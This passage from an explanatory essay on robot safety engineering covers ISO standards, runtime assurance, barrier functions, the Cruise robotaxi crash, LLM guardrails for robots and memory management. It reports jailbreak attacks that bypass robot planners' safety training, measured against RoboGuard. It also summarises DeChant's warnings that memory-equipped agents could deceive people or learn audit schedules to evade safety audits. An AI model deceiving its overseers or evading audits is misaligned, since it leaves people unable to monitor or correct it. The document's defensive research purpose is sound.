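The Digit 5, which Agility launched in September 2026, is meant to work without barriers. Agility is aiming for what it calls cooperative safety, in which the robot shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance. Collaborative safety goes further and lets a person and a robot handle the same object at the same time. In an earlier interview with Tech Briefs, Agility's Melonee Wise said that no humanoid was even cooperatively safe.

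According to Claims Journal, the new robot has sensors and AI software to detect people, and it gives visible and audible warnings before it moves. Public evidence for its safety features is still thin:

| Feature | What the company has stated | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Work without barriers | The Digit 5 can share a space with people at a safe distance | Agility's 65,000 operating hours tell us little about this, because earlier models worked behind barriers |
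| Reaction to people | The robot stops or sits to avoid a collision | Press accounts of the robot's behaviour, without a failure rate |
| Detection of people | The software runs on a safety computer from the chipmaker NVIDIA | Plans for checks and outside certification |
| Safety PLC | The safety functions on the earlier Digit's PLC meet level d | Trade press reports of the company's statement |

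Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes the Digit 5 dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner, which is evidence that the robot can get low by itself. To judge the design, an outside engineer would also need to know how often it fails to detect a person, how far it travels before stopping, how often it falls, and what happens when it is carrying its full load of about 50 pounds (23 kg). Agility's launch statements don't include these figures. Koetsier (2026) argues in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that a polished demonstration reveals little about the rare and messy situations that decide whether a robot is safe.

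The detection software deserves the closest attention because it depends on AI, even though it doesn't depend on the planner. If it misses a person in the aisle, the PLC won't trigger the protective stop, even if every circuit works. In an earlier experiment, the vision model on the Spot robot missed a person in one of 16 images. That was a different system with no safety role, but a safety function would need to be far more reliable.

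Agility seems to recognise the problem, and argues that makers should measure how often such models fail, detect the failures, and keep monitoring the robots after delivery in case performance drifts. NVIDIA says the two companies will check Digit's software, AI components and cybersecurity against several standards, including ISO 13849, before an outside body certifies them. A sensor that reacts to any nearby object, not only people, would reduce the dependence on AI but cause more unnecessary stops.

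### Which standard covers which robot

A humanoid doesn't fit neatly into the existing standards, which separate robots mainly by workplace. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes household products, places open to the public, and the hazards that arise when an arm moves around on a mobile platform. ISO 13482 covers service robots outside industry. Neither standard therefore fully covers a walking robot in a factory, and ISO gave this gap as the reason for proposing ISO 25785-1.

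| Standard | Covers | Leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots and their installations, where the public has no access or only restricted access | Homes, public places and hazards from moving around | Published in 2025 |
| Revision of ISO 13482 | Service robots in personal and professional use | Industrial and medical robots, toys, and robots faster than 20 km/h | Final draft awaiting approval in June 2026, to replace the 2014 edition |
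| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that balance actively | Homes, public places, and robots under full remote control | Committee draft under review in June 2026 |

The final draft of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* is close to publication. ISO 25785-1 will probably take longer. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), work on it began in July 2025 with a three-year timeline, which suggests completion in mid-2028. Novanta, a robot component maker and member of the working group, reports that the group wants to set safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to reach them.

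Two other ISO drafts are at an earlier stage. *Robotics — Safety requirements* would set out requirements common to industrial and service robots, and *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* leaves balancing robots to ISO 25785-1.

A humanoid in a home would come under ISO 13482. The 2024 draft of its revision covers instability when a robot travels, carries a load or collides with something, so makers of home humanoids wouldn't have to wait for the factory standard. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil in a factory might well fall outside the standards there, because both ISO 10218-1 and the ISO 25785-1 draft exclude loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal or acid.

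China is moving faster. Its first six humanoid standards take effect on 1 April 2027. In December 2026 the industry ministry also asked for comments on plans for nine mandatory ones, including standards for mechanical and electrical safety, as reported by 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, an article from the Xinhua news agency. (How much a standard counts towards legal approval is a matter for testing and approval.)

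### A gentle placement on a hot hob

At 08:26 the kitchen robot lowers the plastic tray onto the hot plate. Nobody is within 2 m, the arm is moving slowly, and the tray presses on the plate with little more than its own weight, so none of the protective functions triggers, even though all of them are working.

A person's presence nearby might not prevent the accident. If someone had walked past at 08:25, the robot would have stopped with the tray in its gripper, then resumed the same plan once they had left, delaying the accident by a minute. If the owner noticed the danger and rushed over while the tray was just above the plate, the robot could freeze there and hold the plastic in the heat. Switching to a simpler controller mid-movement might stop the arm more smoothly, but a controller that uses only distance, speed and force would have no information about the hob.

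Koetsier argues that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something has already gone wrong in its decision-making. The tray example shows that such a mistake can also do harm without a collision. The service-robot draft at least separates the two dangers, with one clause on autonomous decisions and actions and others on collisions and physical contact.

Engineers could move the earlier rule about plastic and hot surfaces out of the harness and into a protective function with its own temperature sensor. This is worth doing for common and serious hazards that a sensor can measure. But the protective function wouldn't stop the robot from bringing a guest the grandfather's tablets.

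## Checking a changed plan before and during motion

Suppose the owner turns on the hob slightly later, while the robot's arm is carrying the tray towards it, and this time a camera sees the knob turn. The robot now has correct information, but its plan has become dangerous. It has to change the plan while its arm is moving the tray, and a badly managed change can itself cause an accident.

### Six steps from the old plan to the new one

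| Step | With the tray | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the event | A camera sees the knob turn | The arm carries on to the hob |
| 2. Stop or hold | The arm draws back from the hob and keeps its grip | The arm freezes with the tray just above the hot plate |
| 3. Confirm that the old action has ended | The joints are at rest and the placing skill sends no more commands | Old and new commands move the arm at the same time |
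| 4. Refresh observations | The robot looks again at the hob, the worktop, the gripper and anyone nearby | The new plan relies on the same outdated records |
| 5. Check the new plan | The worktop is clear and cool, and the arm's path avoids people and the hot plate | The robot swaps one hazard for another |
| 6. Start | The arm moves while the harness keeps checking these conditions | A change after step 5 goes unnoticed |

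A protective stop may carry out the second step by itself, but the robot still needs the other steps before it moves again.

With a slow planner, the observations from step 4 are already several seconds old when the arm starts moving. Gao and colleagues describe a design in which the learned model only proposes actions, and an independent mechanism authorises each one if it is admissible and based on fresh information. In the kitchen, that mechanism could quickly recheck the worktop just before the arm moves, and send the robot back to step 4 if a hand has appeared there.

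### Why a cancel request is not enough

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* separates a cancellation into three states: requested, accepted and completed. A skill that replies to a cancel request may only have accepted it, so the arm may still be moving. An arm moving at 1 m/s that takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake will travel another 30 cm, which could be enough to put the tray on the hot plate.

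Software can also cancel a skill call faster than an arm can stop. A preview version of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 2 cancels its reasoning and its pending skill calls when the user interrupts. The planner can start on the new instruction at once, but the harness still has to check what the arm is doing. Some skills compute the next batch of movements while the arm carries out the current one, so commands may already be queued.

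The harness needs evidence from the body that the old action has ended. The joint sensors should show almost no movement for a short time, the queue should be empty, and the gripper should still register the tray. If this evidence doesn't arrive, the harness should treat the arm as moving and trigger a stop through a separate channel.

### Simplex: a trusted controller in reserve

The arm still needs checking once it is moving again. Runtime assurance means monitoring a complex controller in operation and switching to a simpler, trusted one before a safety limit is crossed. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this as a high-performance controller that runs the system until safety conditions are threatened, when a verified baseline controller takes over.

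To set the switching rule, engineers first work out the recoverable region, the set of situations from which the baseline controller can keep the robot safe. The monitor must switch to the baseline controller while the robot is still inside this region, early enough to allow for delays in sensing and switching.

Take a robot that drives towards a wall at speed $v$ and has to stay at least 0.5 m away from it. Its baseline controller simply brakes, at a rate $a$. If the total delay is $\tau$ and the distance reading can be wrong by $\varepsilon$, the monitor should switch as soon as the distance $d$ satisfies

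$$d \le 0.5 + v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + \varepsilon$$

At 1 m/s, with a 0.1-second delay, braking at 2.5 m/s² and an error of up to 0.1 m, this gives 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9 m. Beyond that distance, the complex controller can operate without restriction, even if nobody understands how it works.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the complex controller. If it returned control at 0.91 m, the complex controller might drive forward again, and the robot would jerk back and forth. Waiting until 1.2 m would prevent most of this jerking.

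The recoverable region is easy to calculate for a robot on a straight line, but much harder for an arm. Gao and colleagues note that the computation required by exact grid-based methods grows exponentially with the number of variables. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables, one position and one speed per joint, so even ten values for each gives 100 trillion combinations. Engineers usually have to approximate, which may weaken the guarantee.

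The baseline controller also has to suit the load. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a filter for a car that mixes braking into the driving commands when the stopping margin gets too small. Braking harder or sooner never reduces that margin, so caution is simple to define. Caution is harder to define for a household robot because, as *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) points out, abrupt braking may spill a hot drink.

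### A barrier function for a robot approaching a wall

Simplex replaces the complex controller's command altogether. A control barrier function can correct the command and leave as much of it intact as possible. Engineers define a quantity $h(x)$ that is positive when the robot's state $x$ is safe and zero at the limit. For the same robot and wall, $h = d - 0.5$. A command $u$ is acceptable if

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

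Here $\dot h$ is how fast $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineers choose. The robot may therefore approach the limit, but it must do so more slowly as it gets closer. If the condition always holds, $h$ never falls below $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so a robot that starts inside the limit never crosses it.

If $u$ is the robot's speed towards the wall, the distance shrinks at that speed, so $\dot h = -u$. The condition becomes $u \le \alpha(d-0.5)$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, it gives these limits:

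| Distance to the wall | $h$ | Highest allowed speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

If the planner asks for 0.8 m/s when the robot is 1 m from the wall, the filter sends 0.5 m/s, the closest speed that satisfies the condition. With the filter, a robot moving at 1 m/s starts to slow down 1.5 m from the wall, whereas the Simplex monitor would let it continue at full speed to 0.9 m before braking.

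The guarantee fails if its conditions don't hold, and small changes to the example break it in different ways:

- **The robot can't brake hard enough.** With $\alpha = 10$, the formula allows 1 m/s at a distance of 0.6 m. A robot that needs 0.2 m to brake would stop 0.4 m from the wall.
- **The sensor is wrong.** If it reads 0.2 m too far, the robot can come within 0.3 m of the wall while its calculated $h$ stays positive.
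- **The obstacle moves.** If a person 1.5 m away walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the highest allowed speed is 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6 m/s, so the robot has to back away. With a cupboard behind it, no command satisfies the condition.

Gao and colleagues therefore require a filter to have a fallback for when the calculation yields no acceptable command. The filter also needs the right $h$. Engineers could easily write an $h$ that keeps a plastic tray 20 cm from any hot plate, but it would help only if the filter had current data on which plates are hot.

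### Keeping a verified way out

A robot can follow a path that is safe at every point and still end up somewhere it can't stop safely, such as in a narrow gap while carrying a pan of hot oil. Fail-safe motion planning accepts a new path only if a verified route to a safe state remains.

Suppose the robot plans to carry the pan from the hob to a worktop across the room. Its first backup, already verified, is to set the pan down on a cold part of the hob. Before driving the first metre of the new path, it checks that it could stop at the end of that metre and put the pan on a nearby heatproof mat. If the check passes, it drives the metre and the mat becomes its new backup. If the check fails or doesn't finish in time, the robot uses the backup it already has.

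Every accepted stretch of the plan thus includes a backup, so the robot still has one if the planner is slow or wrong, though it may get stuck. Gao and colleagues describe a similar check on single commands, in which a predictive safety filter tests whether a feasible backup path still leads to a safe set of states. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) summarises a variant in which the robot switches to a backup controller whenever it can't certify that a learned action is recoverable.

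Plans are difficult to verify when people are nearby. One cautious method treats every place a person could reach as occupied. A person moving at 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within 0.8 m after half a second, but within 4.8 m after three seconds, which covers most kitchens. If lowering the pan takes three seconds, no path would pass the check with anyone in the room. The maker would have to settle for a weaker guarantee, for example that the robot will be standing still and holding the pan level by the time anyone could reach it.

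*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* notes that most checks of this kind concern immediate dangers such as collisions. Its framework also checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget. A kitchen robot needs a similar check before it leaves a pot simmering, to confirm that it will have enough battery to come back and turn off the hob.

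### The Cruise crash: a fallback for the wrong collision

A robot can also carry out a fallback exactly as designed and do harm because it has misjudged the situation. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 6 m, trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

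Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their details into a timeline:

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software classifies this as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
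| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the taxi already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The software reacts to the wheel slip and begins a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

Cruise had programmed its vehicles to reach a "minimal risk condition" after a collision, meaning a stable stop, away from traffic if possible. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose whether to pull over or stay put based partly on where the impact had occurred. It wrongly registered a side impact, so it chose to pull over. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the software had also lost track of where the woman was and was wrong about the taxi's own location.

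Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. The taxi came to a complete stop but started its next movement 0.05 seconds later, without establishing where the pedestrian was. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that the taxi had begun requesting remote guidance but moved before anyone could answer.

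Koopman recommends that after a collision, a vehicle wait briefly for remote staff and not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone who may be underneath. A car waiting in a traffic lane is also a hazard, and Cruise had faced strong criticism for taxis that blocked streets. But remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, so a short wait would probably have been enough.

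A much simpler check, for wheel slip, limited the harm. The pull-over could have continued for up to 30 m, but the software detected the slip and ended the manoeuvre without identifying the cause. A kitchen robot could likewise stop whenever its arm meets more resistance than the planned movement should produce.

Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its vehicles had driven a little over 5 million miles, so more road testing would probably not have revealed the problem in time. In early November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 units of the software and reported that, with its new update, the taxi would have stayed where it was. By then Cruise had installed the update only on its supervised test fleet and planned to update the driverless fleet before putting it back on the road.

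### Checking the order of steps

Barrier functions and backup paths deal with positions and speeds. To check that a robot turns off the hob before leaving the kitchen, engineers can use temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order and time:

$$\Box(\text{leave} \rightarrow \text{hob off})$$

One safety rule requires the hob to be off at any step in which the robot leaves. Before the robot moves, software converts the rule into a small state machine and uses it to check the plan one step at a time. The plan "heat soup, turn off hob, leave" passes, but "heat soup, leave, turn off hob" fails at the second step.

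The result depends on how the harness checks the condition "hob off". If it looks for an earlier "turn off hob" in the robot's log, the plan will pass even if the owner has since turned the hob on again. Requiring a fresh reading of the knobs will catch this.

#### RoboSafe: rules written during the task

*RoboSafe* (2025) uses a second vision-language model to write such rules and check each action before the robot carries it out. When a task begins, this model derives rules about order from the instruction. A rule might require the robot to do one action before another, or to turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on. If the robot is about to break one of these rules, the system inserts the missing action and then returns to the original plan.

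The other half of the system checks the next action in its current setting. The model lists the visible objects, retrieves three similar cases from a memory of safe and dangerous situations, and writes a short logical test, for example that the object in the gripper isn't a knife, fork or hammer. An ordinary Python program runs the test and blocks the action if the test fails.

Its developers tested the system in simulated homes with three kinds of planning agent, all using GPT-4o. These are averages over the three:

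| System | Dangerous instructions carried out | Long tasks planned safely | Safe instructions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 84.1% | 10.0% | 96.2% |
| AgentSpec (rules written by people) | 66.2% | 9.3% | 91.2% |
| ThinkSafe (a model judges each action) | 7.6% | 6.0% | 24.1% |
| *RoboSafe* | 4.8% | 36.7% | 89.0% |

ThinkSafe blocked almost as many dangerous instructions as *RoboSafe*, but it also made the robot fail three quarters of the harmless ones. *RoboSafe* avoided most of those failures. On long tasks, however, almost two thirds of its plans still broke a rule about the order of steps.

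The developers report that checking and executing an action took 0.15 seconds with the guardrail, and executing it without the guardrail took 0.13. The reported time seems too short to include the time a vision-language model needs to write a test. They tried only two dangerous tasks on a physical robot arm, swinging a knife and dropping a wooden block on a figure lying below, and the system stopped both.

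The design has some gaps when applied to a persistent robot. It derives its rules about order from the instruction, but "keep the kitchen tidy" doesn't indicate that someone else may turn on the hob. It counts its time limits in steps, although one step may last a second or several minutes. It also adds new cases to its memory whenever their tests run without a programming error, even if the tests are wrong, so a bad rule could stay in memory and influence later ones.

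#### RoboGuard: a guardrail on a real robot

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a guardrail tested on a physical robot, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal. A person gives RoboGuard general rules, such as not harming anyone, and a language model uses the robot's current map to translate them into a temporal logic formula. This model doesn't receive the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't use them to make it drop a rule. A separate program then checks the planner's proposed plan against the formula. If the plan complies, the program lets it through. Otherwise, it substitutes a plan that does.

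The tests used seven harmful tasks, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person. Without the guardrail, an automated method for bypassing the planner's own safety training succeeded in 92.3% of simulated attempts. With the guardrail, the rate fell to 2.3%, or to 5.2% when the attacker could also see the guardrail's internal state. The robot still completed every safe task.

On the real Jackal, the same attack succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts when the guardrail was off and with none when it was on. If those prompts were a random sample, the guardrail's true failure rate could still be as high as about 8% (at 95% confidence).

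In one trial, the researchers told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The robot's map contained no people at first, so the guardrail allowed it to explore. Once the robot found someone and added them to the map, the guardrail wrote a new rule and blocked the approach. If the robot had failed to detect the person, the guardrail would have had no rule to enforce.

Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the final plan always satisfies the formula. The remaining failures came from the language model that writes the formula, which sometimes missed a rule, for example by not classifying a hammer as a possible weapon. When the team stopped this model from reasoning step by step, the share of attacks that succeeded in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

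### What the proofs assume about perception

RoboGuard combines all three kinds of support these checks can have. A proof covers the comparison between plan and formula, and repeated trials provide statistical evidence for the whole system in similar cases. The translation of rules into logic is heuristic, so it usually works but has no guaranteed limit on how often it may be wrong. *RoboSafe* has statistical evidence from simulation and relies on heuristics for its rules, although a program runs them exactly as written.

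Simplex, barrier functions and fail-safe planning can each come with a proof, but only under assumptions about what the robot perceives:

| Method | What the proof establishes | What it assumes about perception |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The baseline controller takes over while it can still keep the robot safe | The measured state is within a known error, and the delay has a known maximum |
| Barrier function | The robot never crosses the limit set by $h$ | The robot detects every relevant obstacle and measures its distance and movement within a known error |
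| Fail-safe planning | A verified route to a safe state always remains | The robot detects everyone in view, allows for people in hidden areas, and nobody moves faster than assumed |
| Temporal logic | The plan follows the written rules | Labels such as "hob off" and "person in the kitchen" are true |

At 08:25, putting the tray on the hob could pass all four checks, because the path is clear, the arm can stop in time, and the hob is labelled "off". *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter can fail together with the planner if both use the same corrupted camera stream, map or internal state. This is another reason to give the check its own temperature sensor.

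A failure monitor called SAFE uses a robot model's internal signals to predict whether a task is going wrong, and its developers set the alarm threshold using past runs. According to *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), this limits false alarms if new runs resemble the old ones, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor detects failures or that stopping is safe. A persistent robot's runs gradually change as its motors wear and people move the furniture, so the limit on false alarms may no longer hold.

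### How many false alarms a robot can afford

False alarms matter because someone has to deal with each one. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) estimate that the acceptable false-alarm rate is only 2.0–3.3%, even for an ideal failure detector. They studied two robot control models in simulated table-top tasks, where an alarm stops the robot and restarts the task from the beginning.

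The limit is the point at which needless resets cost as much as the detector saves. For a detector that recognises every failure immediately, it is:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{S}{K}$$

Here $p$ is the share of runs that would fail, $S$ is the saving from ending a failed run early, and $K$ is the loss from a needless reset. For one model, 13.7% of runs failed. A failed run lasted 220 steps, which the researchers counted as 0.23 resets. They counted a false alarm as about 1.30 resets, one for the reset itself and 0.30 for repeating the task. The limit is therefore (0.137 / 0.863) × 0.23 / 1.30, or about 2.8%. The exact limit depends on when the false alarms occur, and ranges from 2.8% to 3.3% for this model and from 2.0% to 2.4% for the other.

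Real monitors did much worse than the ideal one. A simple monitor that raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress detected 87.9% of the first model's failures, but only after 133 steps on average. This delay lowered its false-alarm limit to 1.0%, while its actual false-alarm rate was 7.3%. A monitor modelled on SAFE had a target false-alarm rate of 5% but an actual rate of 26.5% on new tasks. In the main tests, no monitor was clearly better than letting every run continue to the end.

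These limits account only for wasted time, so using them for protective stops would be a mistake. Every failure in the study was a simulated robot running out of time, so nobody could get hurt. If stopping each failure also prevented damage worth two resets, the same formula would allow about 27% false alarms. When a failure could burn someone or break a bone, a maker should accept far more needless stops.

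Needless stops can also make a robot less safe, though, because they give its owner a reason to make the alarm less sensitive. A robot that does 200 jobs a day with a 7.3% false alarm rate would stop for no reason about 14 times a day, and its owner would soon want that change. *Who Improves the Robot?* warns that raising the alarm threshold only to reduce interventions can hide a real decline in safety.

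A less disruptive response to each alarm may work better than a higher alarm threshold. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replaced the reset with a short scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, sometimes let go of the object, and drew back before trying again. This reduced the added burden of the alarms by a factor of 3 to 13. Letting go of a pan of hot oil would be unsafe, but for many household alarms the robot could hold still and look again.

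## Controls on what the robot remembers

The proofs behind these checks hold only if labels such as "hob off" are true, and many of those labels come from the robot's memory. A robot maker can't keep out every false record, but it can control what the robot records, how long a record counts as current, which actions the robot may base on it, and what else is deleted along with it.

### Writing: separating observations from conclusions

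When the robot stored "tray put away" at 08:26, it had observed only a tray at rest and an empty gripper, and it wrongly concluded that the tray had been put away. If the harness stores observations and conclusions separately, a later check can discard the conclusion and keep the observation.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how software agents keep evidence, recommends storing raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revised entries as different types. Each entry should also carry its source, time, confidence and supporting evidence. If the harness doesn't save these details at the start, a later check can use only the entry's wording.

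What people tell the robot needs a type of its own. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *WorldLines*, describe ObsMem, a memory system for household robots that stores "the laptop is on the sofa" differently depending on whether the robot saw it there or heard about it from someone. It also labels each stored fact:

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Fresh | The robot saw it directly and knows of no later event that could have changed it |
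| Stale | Someone only reported it, or a later event could have changed it |
| Uncertain | Several later events could have changed it |
| Contradicted | Other evidence conflicts with it |

ObsMem scored 0.713 out of 1 on 310 questions about life in simulated homes, while the best of four other systems scored 0.575. The simulator identified which events the robot could see, but a real robot would have to work that out for itself.

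These labels would probably not have prevented the tray accident. The robot had no sign that anyone had touched the hob at 08:20, so it would still have treated the entry as fresh at 08:25. The rules don't account for an entry's age, so they also need an expiry time.

The harness should also store both when a fact was true and when the robot recorded it, as several of the agent memories described in *Time and Space* (2026) do. If the owner says at 08:30 that they turned the hob on at 08:20, an investigator can then tell that the robot didn't have this information at 08:25.

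A record from a good source can still be out of date. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a genuine booking confirmation, which remains traceable to its source after someone has cancelled the booking.

### Storage: how long a fact lasts

Most robots that keep long-term maps correct an entry only when a new observation contradicts it, according to *PreSIST* (2026). An expiry rule lowers the robot's confidence in an entry as time passes, even without new observations. In the simplest version, a fact that changes at an average rate $\lambda$ is still true after time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$.

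The rate varies enormously. Canh, Zhang and Chong (2026), in *Which Objects Stay?*, give a hand-made table of how long objects stay in place, from 1 to 3 days for a mug to 10 years for a fridge. They then tested such tables in 120 simulated sequences of visits, using a penalty that is highest for confident mistakes:

| Source of the rate | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Hand-made table | 0.545 |
| One rate for every object | 0.326 |
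| Histories of similar-looking objects, adjusted for each object | 0.265 |

The table of rates by object type did worse than a single rate for all objects. One reason is that the vision model identified the exact type only about a third of the time, but even with correct types the penalty was 0.390. The simulator also put the table at a disadvantage because it didn't set its rates by object type, but the table did worse than the single rate in scans of real rooms too. A robot maker should therefore measure these rates and let the robot adjust them, so that a mug that never leaves its shelf gets a longer lifetime than one in daily use.

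The robot's memories of a hob need to expire at several rates, because the knob positions may change within ten minutes even if the hob stays in the same place for ten years.

#### A record and an expiry rule for the hob

Suppose someone turns the hob on once an hour on average around breakfast, and once in 100 hours at night. The chance that someone has turned it on since the last reading is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$:

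| Age of the reading | Around breakfast | At night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.06% | 0.0006% |
| 1 minute | 1.7% | 0.02% |
| 25 minutes | 34% | 0.4% |

At 08:25, the robot's entry had about a one-in-three chance of being out of date. A one-minute limit reduces that chance to 1.7%, which is low enough for choosing where to look for space but not for putting plastic on a plate. People cook in bursts, so the maker should use the rate for the busiest part of the day.

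| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | All four knobs at zero; nothing known about the temperature of the plates |
| Type and source | Observed, one head-camera image from 1 m away |
| True at, recorded at | 08:00, 08:00 |
| Confidence when written | 97% |
| Valid for planning | 1 minute |
| Valid for putting down something that could melt or burn | Never; the robot needs a temperature reading less than 2 seconds old |
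| Expires early if | Someone enters the kitchen, or another reading disagrees |
| After expiry | "Unknown", which the robot treats as hot |
| Entries that depend on it | "The tray can go on the hob" |

Expiry changes an entry's status but doesn't delete the entry. Only entries that record a safe condition should expire. "Plate cool" can expire to "unknown", but "plate hot" should stay in force until a sensor finds the plate cool.

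Canh and colleagues remove an object from the map when its estimated chance of still being there falls below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 20% to 50% lowered the rate of stale entries from 13.7% to 1.9% but raised the rate of premature removals from 4.5% to 8.5%. They chose 50% because it gave the lowest average of the two rates. This average treats both errors as equally bad, which is reasonable for ordinary objects such as mugs but not for hazards such as hot plates.

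### Retrieval: looking again before a hazardous action

*Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026), a joint statement from a summit on AI data, recommends that an agent look for evidence whenever its confidence in a memory is low. It compares this to a computer checking whether a saved copy of a file is out of date. The harness has to recalculate the confidence when a memory is used. The hob entry's 97% was right at 08:00, but by 08:25 the correct figure was 0.97 × 0.66, or about 64%.

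Whether the robot should recheck a memory should also depend on what it is about to do. A mistake about where a cup is wastes a trip, but a mistake about the hob may start a fire, so the robot should measure the hob plate however confident it is in its memory.

A robot can't recheck everything it remembers. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studies agents that can verify only a limited number of inherited memories, and that miss a correction unless they check the right memory. A robot should first check the records that would permit a dangerous action.

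Software outside the planner has to enforce this rule. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) describes PHILIA, a home-robot system in which stored text can help interpret a request but can't directly influence low-level control. The planner must combine that text with current observations and safety constraints before it sends a request, and software on the robot then runs its own real-time checks.

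### Deletion: removing what the robot derived

The owner might delete the three records of interrupted vacuuming after the robot has already turned them into a summary ("the owner works at home in the mornings") and a rule ("vacuum when the owner is out"). Both could survive the deletion. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) notes that some memory systems keep the same information as raw conversation, extracted facts and compressed notes, so deleting one copy leaves the others. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) adds cached outputs and learned skills to the list.

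*Forgetting Without Restarting*, a 2026 study of software agents that keep running, found that deleting a stored record did nothing to stop the agents from leaking the information in it. Telling an agent to forget the information also failed once testers probed for it. The method that worked was to return the agent to the point just before it received the information and recompute the affected steps. The result was indistinguishable from a full reset and needed up to nine times less recomputation.

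A robot can't repeat last month's housework, but when its owner deletes a record, its harness can rebuild summaries and rules from the records that remain. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a system that finds what needs rebuilding by following links from the deleted record to everything derived from it. The system distinguishes entries that depend only on that record from entries with other support. If the owner deletes one of the three vacuuming records, the harness should reconsider the rule using the other two, and if the owner deletes all three, it should delete the rule as well. The hob record needs a field listing the entries that depend on it so that the harness can find them.

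Deleting memories can also create a hazard. An owner who deletes the robot's memories of an evening with guests may also delete its only record that a shelf wobbled. The harness could keep the note "shelf loose" while deleting the images, names and conversation.

### DeChant's risks, benefits and principles

Chad DeChant, a computer scientist at Columbia University, discusses many of these controls in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*. The paper is a conceptual argument with no experiments, and it names four risks.

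- **Deception:** To keep up a complicated lie, an agent has to remember what it did and what it told people.
- **Unwanted retention:** An agent may remember things its user would rather it forgot, and share them.
- **Unpredictability:** Nobody can know before deployment which memories an agent will collect or how it will combine them. A robot that once saw its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour might later enter the neighbour's flat to get some, without understanding that the owner had asked permission.
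- **Situational awareness:** An agent could learn when safety audits take place and what they cover, and so evade them.

DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4 deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. This is weak evidence about lasting memory, because the scratchpad was only a crude form of it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues have since strengthened the evidence that memory makes agents unpredictable. They found that office assistants became less safe as harmless records accumulated.

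The paper also grants that memory can make agents safer. People can't watch a robot all day, but they can use its memories to monitor what it did and explain why. They can shape its future plans by choosing which memories it keeps, and an authority could inspect those memories to confirm that nobody had misused the robot. People can withhold information about a robot's own past from it unusually easily, because the robot can't look it up on the internet.

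DeChant proposes four principles:

| Principle | What it would mean in the kitchen | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People can interpret memories | The owner can ask why the tray went on the hob and find the 08:00 entry | A compressed memory needs a reliable translation into words or images |
| Users can add and delete memories | The owner can add "never use the hob as a shelf" | Summaries and rules may survive a deletion |
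| Memories are detachable | A technician can remove the memory and test the robot without it | A memory spread through a neural network is hard to separate |
| The agent can't edit its memories | The robot can't change "missed the bin" to "cube in the bin" | The robot has to correct stale records |

PHILIA's memory consists of ordinary text files, which people can read, edit and move to another system. This fits the first three principles well but doesn't by itself satisfy the fourth, because any program with permission to write to a text file can change it.

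### Correcting a record without rewriting history

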